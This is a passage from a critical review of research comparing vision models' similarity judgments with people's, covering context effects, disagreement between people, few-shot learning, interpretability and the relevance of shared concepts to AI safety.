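where xᵢ and xⱼ are the adjusted representations of the two images, scaled to length 1, and A_c is a matrix that a small network computes from the context image. If A_c is the identity matrix, the formula gives the ordinary cosine. Training penalises large departures from it, so the context can shift the similarities but has to earn each shift by predicting people's choices better.

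The human judgments came from a large dataset by Roads and Love (2021). Participants saw nine ImageNet validation pictures in a grid and chose the two most similar to the one in the centre. Born and colleagues turned each trial into six triplets, each containing the two chosen pictures and one of the six unchosen ones. The unchosen picture counted as the odd one out and the central picture as the context. In one example, the triplet was a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart, with a deer as the context. People's choices made the canoe the odd one out. A model without access to the context picked the dog, while the context-sensitive model picked the canoe.

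Adding context improved accuracy by up to 15 percent over a similar model that ignored it. Context helped with all six networks (an ImageNet classifier, DINOv2, SigLIP and the AligNet version of each), so AligNet training had not made it unnecessary.

This is good evidence that context carries information, but weaker evidence against fixed representations. Participants compared each of the three pictures with the deer, not with one another, and the context-free model was not given the deer. In a fixed space that included the deer, the dog and the cart might also have been closer to it than the canoe was. A fairer test would give both kinds of model the central picture and measure which two of the others are nearest to it.

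Models that give each object one fixed position also do well on the standard THINGS task, and one of them, VICE, comes close to the noise ceiling. In a triplet of random objects, the third object supplies nearly all the context that matters, and averaging over millions of triplets removes most of the rest. A model can therefore match the THINGS judgments almost perfectly and still be unable to shift its attention as people do when they have a purpose in mind. A poor score, in turn, may come from weights that suit a different question, and changing the photographs or labels might not correct it.

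### Whose similarities?

Comparisons between models and people usually average the judgements of many participants. Suppose a triplet contains a tomato, a strawberry and a cucumber. Half of the participants attend to colour and always pair the tomato with the strawberry, and the other half think of salad and always pair the tomato with the cucumber. The average gives each of these two pairs a probability of 0.5, as if every participant had chosen between them at random. A network trained to reproduce that average would learn to give both pairs equal probability, although each participant always chose the same one.

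Some of the disagreement in THINGS probably comes from consistent differences between people, because people agreed with their own earlier answers much more often than with one another. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, acknowledge that their averaged judgments may not represent any individual participant, but note that it is difficult to collect enough judgments from one person to replace the average.

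In *Aligned Machine*, Li, Groos and Bent (2026) argue that researchers should treat disagreement as information instead of noise. They built a public website that shows two pairs of items, each item a word or a photograph, and asks which pair is more alike. In the first release, 115 volunteers made 25 choices each, covering 872 different comparisons. Five image-text models agreed with people on 59 to 64 percent of the comparisons that used only photographs, where guessing would give 50 percent.

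People often disagreed too. When exactly two people answered the same comparison, they agreed 52.8 percent of the time. Agreement corrected for chance (κ) was only 0.056 for these comparisons and 0.077 for those with exactly three answers. Li and colleagues interpret the variation as real differences in how people understand similarity.

Their data do not establish this. The website formed its pairs by shuffling a list of words, so many comparisons probably had no sensible answer. No participant answered the same question twice, so someone with an unusual but stable view looks the same as someone who clicked at random. Li and colleagues recognise the problem and plan to repeat comparisons in the next version.

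The low figures are also weak evidence about photographs. The comparisons that used only words or only photographs, 100 of each, received nine or ten answers each on average, while the 672 that paired words with photographs averaged fewer than two. Nearly all the comparisons with two or three answers must therefore have been mixed, and mixed comparisons are presumably harder. People did agree to some extent on the comparisons that more of them answered. Li and colleagues measure disagreement as p(1 − p), where p is the share of people who chose the second pair. Disagreement averaged 0.167 for comparisons with six to ten answers, whereas random guessing would have given between 0.21 and 0.225.

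Experts and non-experts judge similarity differently, and collecting more judgments from both won't remove that difference. A crowd of online workers contains few herpetologists, so its average judgments will place a horned viper and a sidewinder very close together. A model that separates the two snakes will score lower against the crowd's judgments, even though it agrees with the specialists. Dog experts might also find ImageNet's many dog breeds less strange than most people do. The target for a model should therefore depend on who will use it.

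Language and culture may also limit what these comparisons can show, though there is less evidence about them. THINGS began with a list of English words, so it leaves out everyday categories that English speakers do not name. Li and colleagues' website is also restricted to English. When a network departs from English speakers' judgments, the results cannot show whether it also departs from other people's. If a network trained on American photographs matches American participants, the agreement may come partly from a shared bias.

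### Why a partial match could be worse than none

A network whose representations match people's more closely is not always more useful. Sucholutsky and Griffiths studied this for few-shot learning, where a network learns a new class from a handful of examples. They describe learning as a conversation in which a teacher sees a new object and answers a student's questions about it, such as "Is it closer to the cat or to the sofa?" The student uses the answers to place the object in its own representation.

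Let ε be the probability that the student's representation would give the opposite answer to such a question. Each answer then carries at most

C(ε) = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information, and the number of answers needed grows in proportion to 1/C(ε). A student who disagrees with the teacher on 10 percent of questions needs about 1.9 times as many answers as one who never disagrees. At 30 percent the factor is 8.4, and at 50 percent no number of answers is enough. Beyond that, learning becomes easier again. At 90 percent the factor is back to 1.9, because a student who knows that nine out of ten answers are reversed can reverse them back. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relation, with the worst learning at a medium level of agreement.

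Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this with 491 ImageNet networks and the similarity ratings that Peterson and colleagues had collected for six sets of photographs. They gave each network between 1 and 80 examples of every class in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, and measured how well it learned. They also tested the networks on ImageNet-A (photographs that tend to mislead models), ImageNet-R (paintings, toys and other renditions) and a set of sketches. The table shows average accuracy for the five networks that matched people best, the five closest to the average match and the five that matched worst. The match is the correlation between a network's similarities and people's ratings.

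| Match with people | ImageNet-A | ImageNet-R | Sketches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest five | 59.9% | 61.6% | 48.1% |
| Middle five | 10.3% | 39.2% | 26.9% |
| Lowest five | 30.9% | 51.3% | 38.1% |

The networks that best matched people also learned best from few examples, and the worst-matched ones again did better than those in the middle. For all 491 networks, Sucholutsky and Griffiths measured how far the match with people lay from the average in either direction. This distance correlated with few-shot learning performance even after they corrected for ImageNet accuracy. They estimate that a network's match with people can predict about 20 percent of the variation in learning from one example per class, provided that the pictures used to measure the match are similar to those used to test learning. The relation was weaker for pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits.

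The right-hand side of the U, where networks match people well, is more convincing than the left. The theory predicts an advantage for a student who disagrees with the teacher more than half the time, but the experiment defines a low match relative to the average network. A network whose similarities were unrelated to people's would disagree with them about half the time. The theory predicts the worst learning at that point and improvement only beyond it. Particular families of networks may also account for part of the left-hand side. The BEiT models, vision transformers that learn by filling in hidden parts of pictures, all matched people very poorly and learned very well from few examples.

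The networks in this comparison that were first trained on the full ImageNet tended to match people better and to learn better from few examples, so the larger dataset may explain both. AligNet provides more direct evidence that matching people helps, because it changed how closely the same networks matched people, although much of the improvement came from its teacher model.

Human categories are the wrong ones for some tasks. Sucholutsky and Griffiths give protein folding, drug design and social network analysis as examples. A model of protein folding should reflect the physical forces involved, and the similarities people see between pictures of proteins would be little help. Human categories can also be wrong for classifying photographs. A doctor choosing an antivenom needs to know which snake bit the patient, so a model that treats two species as alike because most people do would be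 worse for this purpose. Sucholutsky and Griffiths also warn that a model that closely matches human judgments may reproduce or amplify any social biases they contain.

### Broad agreement and interpretable features

A match with human representations might be valuable even where it does not improve accuracy, if it makes a model easier to understand. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Capability ≠ Interpretability* with six vision transformers: two ordinary classifiers and the general-purpose models DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP. For each model, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites a representation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as a wheel or a patch of fur.

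Participants saw pictures that strongly activated a feature, with the relevant regions marked. They either clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new picture or described the feature in their own words. The analysis used about 13,400 responses from 377 people. On the clicking task, where chance is 50, the larger of the two ordinary classifiers scored 86 and the four general-purpose models scored between 71 and 80. Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy, since they felt surest about DINOv2's features, which had the lowest clicking score.

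A model's performance at classifying pictures, dividing them into regions or grouping parts of the same object did not significantly predict how interpretable its features were. Features were more interpretable in models that agreed more with people about broad similarities, at least on THINGS, where this agreement correlated at 0.84 with the clicking score and at 0.85 with how well the descriptions fitted the pictures. Interpretability showed no such relation to agreement about fine similarities, such as those between two kinds of butterfly, or to using the same regions of a picture as people.

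The correlation may arise because THINGS scores depend on broad groupings. People probably find a feature easier to name if it responds to food or to animals than if it responds to a mix of both, and they don't need to know how the model arranges different fruits to name it.

But with only six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5 percent level in an exact test, so the THINGS result is borderline. On Levels, the dataset collected to test AligNet, the correlation with clicking was 0.71 and not significant. The absence of a relation with performance is just as uncertain. The correlation between how well models divided a picture into regions and how well people's descriptions fitted was −0.77, which could become significant with a few more models. Colin and colleagues also found that agreement with people predicted interpretability less well than how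 far a feature's responses were confined to a small part of the picture. A direct test would measure interpretability before and after AligNet training, which changes a model's agreement with people but not its design.

### Shared concepts and AI safety

Safety researchers are interested in representational alignment because instructions depend on concepts. If someone tells a household robot to throw away the rubbish and keep the ornaments, the robot has to classify objects as its owner would, including ones they have never discussed. Sucholutsky and Griffiths compare the problem to a meeting between a sixteenth-century alchemist and a modern chemist, who know the same materials but would struggle to learn from each other's experiments or explain what they value because they categorise the world differently. On this view, a machine has to share our representations before it can share our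 values. Shared representations would also help people to check a system, since a doctor or an engineer can judge a decision better if it is based on something they recognise.

The tests in use cover only a small part of what this would require. THINGS contains only highly concrete nouns, which excludes *harm*, *consent* and *permission* by design. A model could represent all 1,854 objects exactly as people do and still disagree with them about what counts as harm. Photographs of single objects also leave out most relations, including ones that matter for safety, such as whether a knife is on a table or in a child's hand. Bowers and colleagues reported in 2023 that current networks failed to represent objects in terms of their parts and the relations between them, even after training designed to teach this.

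The scores also don't show how far the agreement extends. Bowers and colleagues cite Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam, who found that networks matched human brain activity much less closely for unfamiliar objects than for familiar ones. A model's agreement with people on ordinary mugs and dogs is therefore an unreliable guide to how it will classify something new. This matters for safety because problems are most likely in situations unlike those developers tested.

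Developers often give outside researchers access only to a model's answers, so they cannot measure its internal representations. They can instead ask the model to judge similarities, but these judgments can differ from the similarities measured in its representations, as Du and colleagues found with Qwen2-VL. Neither method shows which similarities the model uses when it carries out a task. To find out, researchers would have to change the objects or their surroundings during the task and observe whether the model's actions change as a person's would.
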